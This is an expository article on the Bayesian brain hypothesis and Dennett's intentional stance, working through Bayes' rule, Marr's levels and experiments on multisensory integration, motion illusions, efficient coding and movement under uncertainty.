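# The Bayesian Brain Hypothesis and the Intentional Stance

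## What the two accounts claim

The Bayesian brain hypothesis is a family of theories in cognitive science and neuroscience according to which nervous systems perceive and act by approximating probabilistic inference. They combine expectations based on past experience with current sensory signals. The intentional stance is a strategy for explaining behaviour, which the American philosopher Daniel Dennett set out in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Someone who adopts it treats a person, an animal or a machine as a rational agent, assigns it beliefs and desires, and works out what it would do if it acted sensibly on them. The two accounts come from different disciplines, but they often apply to the same physical movement.

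Suppose a glass slides off a waiter's tray and the waiter catches it with their free hand. A Bayesian theorist would describe the catch as inference in the waiter's brain. Signals from the eyes are noisy and slow, so the glass has moved by the time the brain has processed them. The brain has to estimate where the glass will be by combining these signals with a lifetime's experience of how things fall, and it should give more weight to whichever is more reliable. Philosophers call this kind of description subpersonal because it is about states and processes of parts of a person, such as neural circuits, and not of the person.

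Anyone else in the room would instead say that the waiter saw the glass falling, believed it would smash, wanted it whole, and thought a hand underneath would save it. This explanation is about the waiter, not circuits or numbers, and it shows why the catch was the sensible thing to do for someone with those beliefs and that desire. It also supports predictions, such as that the same waiter would probably have let a paper napkin fall.

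### Bayes' rule

The first description rests on a piece of probability theory that bears the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. In words: the probability of a hypothesis given some data equals the probability of the data given the hypothesis, times the probability the hypothesis had beforehand, divided by the overall probability of the data. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and D for the data:

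P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability given to a state of the world before the current evidence arrives. P(D|H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that state were true. P(H|D) is the posterior, the probability of that state after combining the prior with the likelihood.

For example, an animal is waiting for a stimulus that will appear on its left or right, and experience has led it to expect the right with probability 0.8. It then receives faint evidence, which has probability 0.4 if the stimulus is on the right and 0.6 if it is on the left. Prior times likelihood is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for the right and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the left. These add up to 0.44, the overall probability of this evidence, so the posterior for the right is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73.

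Although the evidence favoured the left, the animal should still bet on the right, only a little less confidently than before. An animal with no expectation either way would have put the probability of the right at 0.4 and bet on the left. Enough evidence can outweigh the prior. If equally faint, independent evidence for the left keeps arriving, the probability of the right falls to 0.64 after the second piece, 0.54 after the third and 0.44 after the fourth, when the left becomes the better bet.

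To do this sum the animal needs more than a prior. It needs a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the sensory signals they produce. Here the whole model fits in a table:

| | Faint evidence arrives | It does not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus on the right | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Stimulus on the left | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

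The model runs from causes to signals, and inference reverses this direction. Since the animal has the signal, it keeps the first column, discards the second, and works out what share of the 0.44 belongs to each side.

Real perception is much more complicated. In his commentary *The Bayesian brain*, Dobromir Rahnev (2019) points out that the brain's response to a tilted bar depends on the bar's colour and size, the lighting, the background, and the observer's attention and arousal, among dozens of other things. An exact calculation would have to sum over all the values these could take. For many forms of response, no real brain could do this. A brain also has to learn what kinds of thing the world contains, whereas the animal in the example knew in advance that there were only two possibilities. In most versions of the hypothesis, therefore, the brain approximates inference.

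Colombo and Seriès explain in *Bayes in the Brain* that choosing a single response takes a cost function as well as a posterior. The cost function specifies how bad each kind of error would be. With a posterior of 0.73 for the right, the animal should turn right if both mistakes are equally bad. But if missing a stimulus on the left is more than about 2.7 times as bad as missing one on the right, perhaps because predators come from the left, it should turn left even though it still thinks the right more probable. Probability and cost play roughly the roles that belief and desire play in the everyday story about the waiter. Philosophers disagree about whether the resemblance goes any deeper, and this is a large part of their dispute about the two accounts.

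### From unconscious inference to the Bayesian brain

Historians of the idea usually begin with Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist. In a passage from the *Physiological Optics* of 1867, translated in Patton's *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, Helmholtz wrote that the mental operations by which people judge that an object is present outside them are mostly unconscious and resemble an inference in their results. The perceiver has direct access only to the stimulation of nerves, which is an effect, and works back from it to a cause. Patton illustrates this with a long shadow on a pavement at dusk. Experience has taught the walker that such shadows usually come from tall buildings, so the walker sees the shadow of a building, perhaps with a window opening in it. If there turns out to be a harbour across the way, the walker sees the shadow of a ship instead, with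 a sail where the window seemed to be.

By the time of his lecture *The Facts of Perception* (1878), Helmholtz had worked out his comparison of perception with a syllogism. The major premise is a rule formed from many past impressions, most of them long forgotten. The minor premise is the new impression. Helmholtz compared this to a native language, which adults understand effortlessly without knowing when or from which examples they learned it. In the same lecture he said he had dropped the phrase "unconscious inference" because followers of the philosopher Schopenhauer were using it for an idea he thought obscure and unjustified. According to *Literal Perceptual Inference*, a philosophical defence of the idea that perception is inference, Helmholtz also doubted whether the word "conclusion" applied to perception in the ordinary sense used for conscious reasoning.

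These passages contain no arithmetic. A syllogism of Helmholtz's kind concludes that an object is a ship or a building, and it can't include a prior probability such as 0.8. Geisler and Kersten's 2002 survey of Bayesian work on perception still traced the framework to his idea of unconscious inference. Much of the mathematics came from machine learning, and *Literal Perceptual Inference* traces a line from Helmholtz through the neural-network models that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues built in the 1980s and 1990s to the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

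The best-known statement of the modern hypothesis is Knill and Pouget's *The Bayesian brain* (2004). They started from growing experimental evidence that people's perceptual judgments come close to the best possible given uncertain information. From this they drew what they called the Bayesian coding hypothesis, that the brain represents sensory information as probability distributions. Several groups had proposed how populations of neurons might do this, but Knill and Pouget wrote that neurophysiological data on the question was "almost non-existent".

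Two decades later the idea had spread well beyond perception. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (Mangalam, 2025), a hostile review, lists action, attention, learning, decision-making and psychiatric disorders among the things researchers now explain in Bayesian terms. It also includes Friston's free energy principle, which is still more general.

### Three strengths of the hypothesis

Rahnev complains that the term "Bayesian brain" has no agreed definition. Researchers use it for at least three claims, which need different evidence.

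The weakest claim is that the behaviour of an animal or person matches the choices that would follow from Bayesian inference. The animal in the example would fit this claim if it went right after one faint piece of evidence and left after four. A sceptic might say that it should also adjust when circumstances change, for instance by going left after the first piece once the stimulus has begun to appear equally often on both sides.

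A stronger claim is that the brain runs an algorithm whose steps approximate the combination of prior and likelihood. This could be false even if the behavioural claim is true. A creature with a fixed list of rules ("up to three pieces of evidence, go right; four or more, go left") would make the right choices in the original experiment without calculating anything. Colombo and Seriès mention such look-up tables, along with statistical regression, as ways of estimating a stimulus without computing with probabilities. They and Rahnev agree that good performance does not establish that the brain runs a Bayesian algorithm.

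The third claim, about representation, is that some pattern of neural activity stands for the probabilities themselves, so that a researcher who knew the code could in principle read off how strongly the animal expected the right. Knill and Pouget's coding hypothesis is a claim of this kind. It is stronger than the behavioural claim, but it does not entail the claim about algorithms. A brain could represent its uncertainty accurately and then combine the probabilities badly. It could also reach nearly the right answer through a weighted average, with weights tuned by trial and error, without representing the prior separately.

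Authors do not always make clear which claim they are defending. Mangalam accuses proponents of presenting the hypothesis as a metaphor when critics press them about mechanism, and as a mechanism when critics complain about metaphor. The accusation may be unfair to many of them, but it is a good reason to distinguish the claims. How literally to take the Bayesian vocabulary is a separate dispute.

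### Marr's levels

The division follows, with one exception, a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr (1982) proposed for understanding any device that processes information. Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. The top level is the problem the device solves and why it is the right problem. The register adds because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles should change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Those conditions are enough to define addition. The middle level is the representation and algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the method of adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register on entirely different hardware.

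Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, and that some phenomena need explaining at one level more than another. He thought that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. But he did not think the top level was enough by itself. His example was the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip back and forth in depth. Marr thought that part of the explanation must be a neural network with two stable states, but that few people would be satisfied with an explanation that left out the two solid shapes the drawing could depict.

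The behavioural claim belongs to Marr's top level and the algorithmic claim to the middle one. The claim about representation also belongs to the middle level, where Marr put the choice of representation, but a theory that particular neurons carry probabilities also makes a claim at the bottom level.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about which level Bayesian models belong to. *Bayesian Perception*, a critical analysis of the field, puts most of them at the top level, as benchmarks for how an ideal observer would perform. Colombo and Seriès put them at the middle level, because they take the problem to be just getting from a noisy signal to an estimate of its cause, and Bayesian inference is one class of methods for solving it. The right placement depends largely on how fully the problem is stated. If the statement includes the prior, the likelihoods and the loss function, the best response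 follows from it, much as addition follows from the shoppers' conditions. On that fuller statement, which seems closer to Marr's own practice, a Bayesian model can be correct at the top level without specifying the algorithm the brain uses.

### Three stances and one question

Dennett also distinguished three ways of predicting what a complicated system will do, using a chess-playing computer as his example. From the physical stance, one predicts its next move from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one predicts the move from its program, assuming that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, one works out which move would be most rational given the computer's goals and its information about the board, and predicts that the computer will make it.

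Much of the literature already places Bayesian models at the top of Marr's levels, and these models include something like beliefs and desires of their own. It is therefore too simple to match Dennett's stances to Marr's levels by putting beliefs and desires at the top, Bayesian algorithms in the middle and neurons at the bottom.

When both accounts describe one goal-directed act, they may be making the same claim, different but compatible claims, or rival claims. If they make the same claim, the waiter's belief that the glass is about to hit the floor is a probability distribution in the waiter's brain, under a more familiar name. If the claims are different but compatible, the belief is related to the distribution more as the shopper's bill is to the wiring of the cash register, and neither description could replace the other. The claims are rivals if they could disagree about the same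 fact. Suppose the waiter knows that the glass is unbreakable plastic and does not care whether it falls, but lunges for it anyway. A Bayesian model of the movement might fit the lunge very well, whereas an observer who relied on the waiter's beliefs and desires would have predicted that the waiter would let the glass fall.

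## How perception combines evidence with expectation

Whether a Bayesian model could fit the waiter's lunge depends on what such models predict, which is easiest to see in a simpler task. Suppose a person judges an object's height by both looking at it and feeling it. The two senses will rarely agree exactly. Bayes' rule specifies how the person should combine the two estimates, and experimenters can test this prediction to within a few millimetres.

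### Combining two signals

Suppose sight gives a height of 10 cm and touch gives 13 cm. Each measurement contains random error. Repeated measurements by each sense would form a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, around the true height. Let the variance, which measures how widely a curve spreads, be 1 for sight and 4 for touch.

For any candidate height x, the likelihood of a measurement m with variance σ² is proportional to exp(−(m − x)²/2σ²). If the two senses make independent errors, the likelihood of getting both measurements is the product of the two likelihoods, so the exponents add up. Provided that all heights were equally probable beforehand, the most probable height is the x that makes this sum smallest:

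(10 − x)²/2 + (13 − x)²/8

At the minimum the slope is zero, which means (x − 10) + (x − 13)/4 = 0, and x = 10.6 cm. The general rule is easier to remember in terms of precision, the inverse of variance. Each signal gets a weight equal to its share of the total precision, and the precision of the combined estimate is the sum of the separate precisions:

estimate = (m₁/σ₁² + m₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

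variance of the estimate = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

In the example the precisions are 1 and 0.25, so sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. The combined variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, which is smaller than the variance of either sense alone. Weighting by precision always reduces the variance, because even a poor signal adds some precision. Averaging the two estimates equally would give 11.5 cm with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using sight alone. Combining the senses would also help less if their errors were correlated, meaning that the eye and the hand tended to err in the same direction at the same time.

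A Gaussian prior enters the sum just as a third measurement would. If objects of this kind average 12 cm with a variance of 4, the estimate rises from 10.6 to about 10.8 cm and its variance falls to 0.67.

### Sight with touch, and sight with sound

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested the rule for sight and touch in 2002. Their observers judged the height of a horizontal bar about 55 mm tall. They saw a three-dimensional, computer-generated bar in a mirror, with their right hand out of sight beneath it. Two robotic devices pushed back against the thumb and index finger as the edges of a real bar would. With this setup, Ernst and Banks could make the seen height differ from the felt height.

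Ernst and Banks first measured how reliable each sense was alone. Observers either saw or felt two bars, one after the other, and judged which was taller. The threshold was the difference in height at which they answered correctly 84% of the time. It was about 8.5% of the bar's height for touch and about 4% for sight. Ernst and Banks could make vision less reliable by randomly shifting the depth of the dots that made up the image, and with the most noise the visual threshold rose to about 20%. Squared thresholds are proportional to variances, so these figures give a predicted weight for vision of about 0.82 with no added noise and about 0.15 with the most.

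Then the observers used both senses at once, on bars whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. Ernst and Banks looked for the bar with equal seen and felt heights that seemed as tall as the conflicting one. Its height showed how much weight the observer gave each sense. As the visual noise increased, this bar's height shifted from the seen height towards the felt height, much as predicted. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial and each bar was present for only a second, so the observers must have adjusted the weights within that second. None of the four noticed the conflict, and they received no feedback.

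The weights alone do not show that people combine the signals, because an observer who relied on sight in 80% of trials and touch in the other 20% would give the same average. That observer's judgments would be more scattered, whereas combining the signals should bring the threshold below that of either sense. Thresholds are therefore a more demanding test than weights, and those that Ernst and Banks measured with both senses were close to the predicted ones. With clear vision, however, the predicted improvement from adding touch is small, from 4% to about 3.6%.

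The effect is largest when the two senses are equally reliable. Alais and Burr (2004) used this fact in a similar experiment on sight and sound, *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet, and the usual explanation had been that vision captures sound. Alais and Burr flashed blobs of light and played clicks at slightly different places. Vision dominated when the blobs were 4° wide, but the click dominated when they were 64° wide and very hard to locate. At intermediate widths, the apparent position was close to the average of the two. They predicted these shifts from measurements of each sense alone, without adjusting any parameter to fit.

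For two equally reliable senses, the rule predicts that combining them lowers the threshold by a factor of √2, or about 1.414. Across six observers, the average improvement over the single senses was a factor of 1.425. For most individual observers, however, the gain over their better sense was too small to distinguish from chance. Alais and Burr had also trained their observers extensively and asked them to imagine each flash and click as a ball hitting the screen. An earlier experiment by Battaglia and colleagues, which differed in several ways, found that vision dominated more than the rule predicts. There is therefore good evidence that people can combine two senses almost as well as possible, but weaker evidence that they do so whenever two signals arrive together.

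Ernst and Banks pointed out that interacting groups of neurons could weight each sense correctly without a separate step to estimate how noisy it is.

### An illusion from a prior

Ernst and Banks applied the rule with a flat prior, so expectation played no part. A prior that is not flat pulls estimates towards what is common, more strongly when the evidence is weak. This can produce illusions. In the best-known example, a pattern of moving stripes looks slower when its contrast is low, and researchers have suggested that this may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

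Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explained the illusion by assuming that the visual system's measurements are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. Their prior is a Gaussian centred on zero speed. They kept the level of noise the same at all contrasts, but a faint pattern produces only small changes in brightness as it moves, so the same noise hides more of the information about its speed. This makes the likelihood broader and gives the prior more influence.

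For a pattern moving along one line, their formula comes down to

estimated speed = true speed × G/(G + k)

where G measures how steeply brightness changes across the pattern, squared and summed over the image, and k depends on the ratio between the noise and the width of the prior. Suppose that G is nine times k at high contrast. The estimate is then 90% of the true speed. Cutting the contrast to a third divides G by nine, because G depends on the square of the contrast, and the estimate drops to 50%.

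A pattern of stripes would be weak evidence on its own, since almost any tendency to underestimate faint things would explain what people see. A rhombus that slides horizontally is a more interesting case. It seems to move diagonally when it is thin and faint, but people see its true direction when it is thin and clear, or fat and faint. Earlier theories had to assume that the visual system used one rule for some of these shapes and a different rule for others.

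Weiss and colleagues start from the ambiguity of a straight edge's motion. Anyone who watches the middle of a long edge through a small hole can tell how fast it is moving at right angles to itself, but not whether it is also sliding along its length. Many velocities are compatible with each edge, and the slowest is the one at right angles to it. Only one velocity is compatible with two edges of different slopes. The sides of a fat rhombus differ enough in slope to identify that velocity even when the image is faint. The sides of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so when noise blurs the evidence from each, a range of velocities fits both almost equally well. The prior favours the slower ones, which are diagonal.

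The model has one free parameter, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior. Weiss and colleagues adjusted it by hand for each experiment, so a close numerical fit is weak evidence for the model. But changing the ratio by a factor of ten in either direction left the predicted pattern for rhombuses the same, and no value makes the model predict that people judge thin rhombuses more accurately than fat ones. The experiments could have contradicted this pattern, so it is better evidence than the fit.

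The model wrongly predicted that the effect of contrast on the perceived speed of stripes would depend on overall contrast. The measured effect depended mainly on the ratio of the two patterns' contrasts and hardly at all on how strong they were overall. Adding a realistic curve for how the eye responds to contrast largely corrected this error. *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception* (Stocker and Simoncelli, 2005) later refined the model to account for how much people's judgments vary from one trial to the next as well. In 2002 there was also no direct evidence that slow motion is more common than fast motion or that people expect it. Weiss and colleagues chose the prior because it was simple and it worked. The dispute over whether priors chosen this way can be trusted concerns the whole field, and it depends on what behaviour can reveal.

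### One source or two

The rule for combining signals is flawed because it combines them even when they come from different events. If a dog barks on the left while a door opens on the right, averaging their positions would place both events in the empty space between them. In Ernst and Banks's experiment on sight and touch, the seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11%, and they expected that observers might discount one sense if the conflict were much larger. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) noted that the studies reporting nearly optimal combination had used visual and tactile stimuli in the same place.

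A Bayesian observer can infer whether two signals came from the same source. *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) describes an observer who considers two hypotheses about a flash and a tone. Either both came from one source, and any difference between their apparent positions is noise, or they came from two unrelated sources. The observer starts with a prior probability that there is one source and updates it using Bayes' rule. Signals that appear far apart are less probable if they share a source than if they don't, because the noise would have to be very large to separate them that much.

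The observer then estimates where the tone would be under each hypothesis and averages the two estimates, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis. The flash's influence on the final estimate therefore decreases gradually as a single source becomes less probable.

To test this, Körding and colleagues presented 19 people with flashes and tones at five positions and asked them to report where they saw each flash and heard each tone. In the model that best fit their reports, vision had an average error of about 2° and hearing about 9°. The model also included a mild expectation that things would be straight ahead and a prior probability of 0.28 that the flash and tone had a single source. Using these average values, the model gives the following results for a flash and a tone that the observer senses at equal distances on either side of straight ahead.

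| Distance between flash and tone | Probability of one source | Shift of the tone towards the flash | Shift as a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.36 | 1.4° | 27% |
| 10° | 0.28 | 2.1° | 21% |
| 20° | 0.08 | 1.2° | 6% |
| 30° | 0.01 | 0.2° | under 1% |

An observer who was certain of a single source would always hear the tone shifted about 76% of the way toward the flash. But vision's influence on where people heard the tone shrank as the distance grew, and Körding and colleagues found that a model with compulsory combination fitted poorly, with an R² of 0.56 (a perfect fit would be 1). Their own model reached 0.97 on the full set of responses. They fitted its four parameters to the same data, so this result is not a prediction like Alais and Burr's. Still, there were 250 data points, and the model also beat several rivals in a comparison that allowed for the number of parameters.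 One rival, which never combined the signals, did far better than the model with compulsory combination, which makes sense if people in this experiment usually thought the flash and the tone were unrelated.

Later work has supported the general picture. The review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* describes how perception gradually shifts from combining signals to separating them as the distance between them grows, with partial combination at intermediate distances. It also cites behavioural evidence for causal inference in people and other primates.

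The details have held up less well. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* (Liu, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 15 people each completed 3,000 trials, some with one sense and some with two. Most earlier models assumed that sensory noise is the same everywhere and that the prior is Gaussian, but Liu and colleagues estimated both shapes from the data. Noise was lowest straight ahead and rose towards the sides before levelling off, and the best-fitting prior had a narrow central peak with broad tails. There were also signs that each sense is noisier when the other is active. This casts some doubt on experiments that measure each sense separately and then assume it is just as reliable when people use both.

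### Percepts that move away from the prior

The models so far all predict that expectation pulls perception towards what is expected, but some percepts shift away from it. Vertical and horizontal contours are more common in natural scenes than oblique ones, so a line tilted slightly from vertical should look closer to vertical than it is. Instead, people see it as more tilted than it is. This looks like evidence against the Bayesian account, or at least like the opposite of the effect its supporters had treated as its signature.

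Wei and Stocker (2015), in *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts*, replied that the earlier models made an unjustified assumption about the likelihood. Researchers usually gave it a symmetrical bell shape to make the mathematics easy. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, an older idea about the senses, neurons have limited capacity and should devote more of it to the most common stimuli. The visual system should therefore measure tilt more finely near vertical and horizontal than in between. If so, the prior shapes the likelihood and makes it lopsided.

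Suppose the visual system registers tilt on an internal scale whose steps are narrow near vertical and wider further out. The signal from a line indicates a tilt of 10°, but noise may have moved it one step either way, so the true tilt could also be 8° or 14°. If 10° has probability 0.5 and the other two values have 0.25 each, the average is 10.5°, which is further from vertical than 10°.

This calculation includes the prior through the spacing of the steps. An efficient scale gives every step an equal share of the tilts that occur in the world, so all steps are equally probable before any signal arrives. When tilt is measured in degrees instead, the prior shifts the estimate towards vertical, but the long tail of the likelihood shifts it away by a larger amount.

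Wei and Stocker, in *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood*, the conference paper that came before, derived a formula for the size of the effect. If p(θ) is the prior probability density of a tilt θ, then

average bias ≈ C × the slope of 1/p(θ)²

where C is a positive number that depends on the noise. As tilts become rarer, 1/p(θ)² rises, so the bias points towards the rarer tilts. The formula holds when the likelihood is narrow and the prior only rises or only falls across it. It also assumes a cost function that penalises the square of the error. A different cost function could give a different bias.

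The account also predicts that noise in the nervous system and noise in the stimulus affect perception differently. Because the scale is uneven, noise in the nervous system makes the likelihood lopsided, which pushes the estimate away from the prior. Symmetrical noise in the stimulus, as when a display contains many short lines at scattered angles, widens the likelihood without making it more lopsided, so it strengthens the prior's pull but not the push away from it. A noisy display should therefore look closer to vertical or horizontal than a clean one at the same average angle. Wei and Stocker found this pattern in published data, where people still saw tilts as exaggerated, but less so when the display was noisy. In their 2015 paper, they also found a match for spatial frequency, which is how fine or coarse a striped pattern is.

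Wei and Stocker took their prior from measurements of natural images, and the theory then fixed the shape of the likelihood. This strengthens the defence, because an explanation that allows biases in both directions could otherwise easily fit any result. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes a series of studies that use the same combination of efficient coding and Bayesian inference to explain both kinds of bias.

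The Bayesian account also limits how much repulsion is possible. *Repulsion from the Prior* (2017), a short technical note, derives this limit from the law of total variance. The variance of the true values equals the variance of a Bayesian observer's estimates plus the average uncertainty that remains after each observation. Uncertainty cannot be negative, so the estimates cannot be more spread out than the true values. An observer who exaggerated every value's distance from a single centre therefore could not be Bayesian under any likelihood, at least with a correct prior and squared-error loss. Tilt perception seems to stay within the limit, because repulsion from vertical and from horizontal both push estimates towards 45°, so the estimates in between bunch together.

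A more serious question is what an efficient code should optimise. Wei and Stocker assumed that it carries as much information as possible about the stimulus, measured in bits. *Bayesian efficient coding* (Park and Pillow, 2026) treats this as one option among many. In their theory, an efficient code depends on a prior, a model of how neurons respond to stimuli, a limit on the neurons' resources, and a cost function that measures how bad a given posterior is. Maximising information corresponds to one choice of cost function.

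In one example from the literature, two students take a multiple-choice exam with four possible answers to each question. The first can always rule out two answers but has no idea which of the other two is right. The second picks the right answer 80% of the time but, when wrong, has no idea which of the other three is right. The first student has slightly more information (1 bit per question versus 0.96) but will score 50% on average, while the second will score 80%. A nervous system that has to act on its best guess may be more like the second student.

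Park and Pillow re-examined a classic piece of evidence for the older view. In 1981, Simon Laughlin had shown that the response of a cell in the blowfly's visual system rises with contrast in almost exactly the way that would maximise information about natural scenes. Park and Pillow found that a code that minimises the square root of the error fits the same data better. The typical gap between theory and measurement falls from 0.051 to 0.015, on a scale where the cell's full range is 1. Other researchers had separately derived the same loss function as the best one for an animal that repeatedly chooses between two options.

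The likelihood in perception therefore depends on the cost function as well as the prior, and the cost function also affects the balance between attraction and repulsion. Park and Pillow acknowledge that several combinations of prior, cost and resource limit can make the same code optimal, and that current data may not be enough to choose between them. They ran into this problem with another blowfly neuron, which responds to motion. With a Gaussian prior, the best fit came from a cost that grows with the error to the power 5.75. With a prior that allowed for more frequent extreme movements, the best power was 8.5.

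## How movement is chosen when outcomes are uncertain

The cost functions in these models of perception measure the error in an estimate. When a person moves, the costs come from the outcome and the effort, such as whether a glass breaks and how hard the person has to lunge for it. Bayesian decision theory extends the account of perception to such choices. According to the theory, the brain computes a posterior over possible states of the world and then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

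### Probability and cost as separate inputs

For an action a, sensory data D and possible states s,

expected cost of a = Σₛ P(s|D) × C(a, s)

where C(a, s) is how bad it would be to take action a if the state were s. Körding and Wolpert (2006), in *Bayesian decision theory in sensorimotor control*, write the rule in terms of utility, which is cost with the sign reversed. They sum over the possible outcomes of an action:

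expected utility = Σ P(outcome|action) × U(outcome)

This form also covers people's uncertainty about their own muscles, since a fast reach rarely ends exactly where the person aimed it.

Suppose a fielder thinks that a ball will land at their feet with probability 0.4, 1 m to their right with probability 0.35, and 4 m to their right with probability 0.25. Even with these probabilities fixed, the best place to stand depends on what the fielder wants to achieve. If only a ball that comes straight to them counts as a catch, they should stay put. If they want to minimize the expected distance they would still have to run, they should move 1 m to the right. If they want to minimize the expected square of that distance, which makes one long run much worse than several short ones, they should move 1.35 m to the right, the average of the three positions weighted by probability.

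When the posterior is Gaussian, the same point minimizes all three expected costs. Researchers using Gaussian distributions can therefore test how people use probabilities without first determining how much errors of different sizes matter to them.

### Reaching with a hidden shift

In an experiment of this kind by Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert, ten people reached for a target 20 cm away without seeing their hand (*Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, 2004). A cursor represented the fingertip, but it disappeared when the reach began, and the computer shifted it sideways. The computer drew each trial's shift from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 1 cm to the right and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm.

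On most trials, the cursor reappeared for a tenth of a second halfway to the target. It was a sharp dot on half of all trials, a cloud of 25 dots on a sixth, and a cloud twice as wide on another sixth. On the rest, it did not reappear. People had to get the cursor onto the target, so someone who thought it was 1 cm too far right should end the reach 1 cm to the left of the target.

Suppose that the cursor seems to be 2 cm to the right. The prior has a precision of 1/0.5² = 4. If the feedback also has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the two get equal weight:

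estimated shift = (4 × 1 + 4 × 2)/(4 + 4) = 1.5 cm

If the feedback is blurrier, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, its precision falls to 1:

estimated shift = (4 × 1 + 1 × 2)/(4 + 1) = 1.2 cm

With no feedback, the estimate is the prior mean of 1 cm. A Bayesian who faces a true shift of 2 cm will therefore miss to the right by an average of 0.5 cm, 0.8 cm and 1 cm respectively. Using the prior still reduces the average error across all trials, because a shift that looks like 2 cm is more often a smaller shift distorted by noise than a larger one.

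Körding and Wolpert compared this strategy with two others. Someone who simply trusted the feedback would be on target on average at every level of blur, but less consistently when the blur was worse. Someone could instead learn by trial and error how far to move for each cursor position, without representing any probabilities. They would need to see where the cursor ended up to learn this, and participants saw that only after trials with the sharp dot. They would therefore have to apply the same rule to the clouds, so blur would not affect their average misses.

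After 1,000 practice trials, people pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target when they had no feedback, almost exactly the average shift. In the next 1,000 trials, their misses grew faster with the size of the shift when the feedback was blurrier or absent. *On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (Duffy, Igan and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the data and reports that misses grew by 0.33 cm per centimetre of shift with the sharp dot, 0.58 cm with the small cloud, 0.69 cm with the large cloud and 1.02 cm with no feedback.

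These numbers don't show that people weighted the feedback optimally, because Körding and Wolpert estimated each person's visual uncertainty from the same misses the model was meant to explain. Ernst and Banks, by contrast, had measured sight and touch separately beforehand. Körding and Wolpert accepted that the match was only qualitative. They also trained six more people on a distribution with two peaks 4 cm apart, and the responses followed the kind of curve that a two-peaked prior predicts. But these six saw where the cursor ended up on every trial, and the blur never changed, so they could have learned the right responses by trial and error.

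Duffy and colleagues made a more basic objection, which they repeated in the published version (Duffy, Hertel and colleagues, 2022). Körding and Wolpert had averaged over trials, and a person who just copied the last shift they saw would also be right on average. In trials without feedback, people did lean towards the last shift they had seen, by 0.29 cm for each centimetre of shift. The running average of all the shifts they had seen had no detectable effect, but this is weak evidence. The running average hardly changes after 1,000 trials, and the standard error of its estimated effect was about 0.9, so the data could not have ruled out even complete reliance on the average. Someone who only copied the last shift would have moved by the full centimetre rather than 0.29 cm. The data fit a person who adjusts their aim slightly after each visible miss, which is enough to learn the average shift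 but not the spread of the shifts.

Duffy and colleagues also concluded that people were no more sensitive to sharp feedback than to blurred feedback. They calculated where the cursor would have ended if the feedback had been accurate, and found that this position depended more on the feedback when it was blurred. But a person who corrected fully would bring the cursor to the target wherever it had appeared, so its final position would not depend on the feedback at all. Stronger dependence therefore seems to mean weaker correction, which would match Körding and Wolpert's report that people corrected less when feedback was blurred. Duffy and colleagues say, however, that they reached their conclusion using other measures too. When other researchers repeated the task with seven new people, the effect of heavy blur reappeared, but the results for the sharp dot and the small cloud were much the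 same.

### Pointing next to a penalty

Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy (2003) made some misses worse than others, unlike in Körding and Wolpert's task. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* describes how they asked people to quickly touch a screen where a green circle partly overlapped a red one. Touching green earned points, touching red lost them, and touching anywhere else did neither. The experiment examined where people should aim, given that nobody can control a fast movement perfectly.

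A simplified version has an exact answer. Let the target be a vertical strip of width w that earns R points, with a wide region along its left edge that costs L points. If touches scatter around the aim point with standard deviation σ, expected points are highest when the person aims to the right of the strip's centre by

σ² × ln(1 + L/R) / w

For a strip 20 mm wide that earns 100 points, this gives:

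| Scatter of touches | No penalty | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 0 mm | 0.6 mm | 1.4 mm |
| 8 mm | 0 mm | 2.2 mm | 5.7 mm |

The best aim point depends on both the size of the penalty and the scatter of a person's touches. Doubling the scatter quadruples the distance between the best aim point and the centre of the target. With a penalty of 500, an unsteady person with a scatter of 8 mm would earn about 26 points per touch by aiming at the centre and about 55 by aiming at the best point. Aiming at the best point would reduce their hits on the target from 79% to 68% of touches, but they would touch the penalty region much less often.

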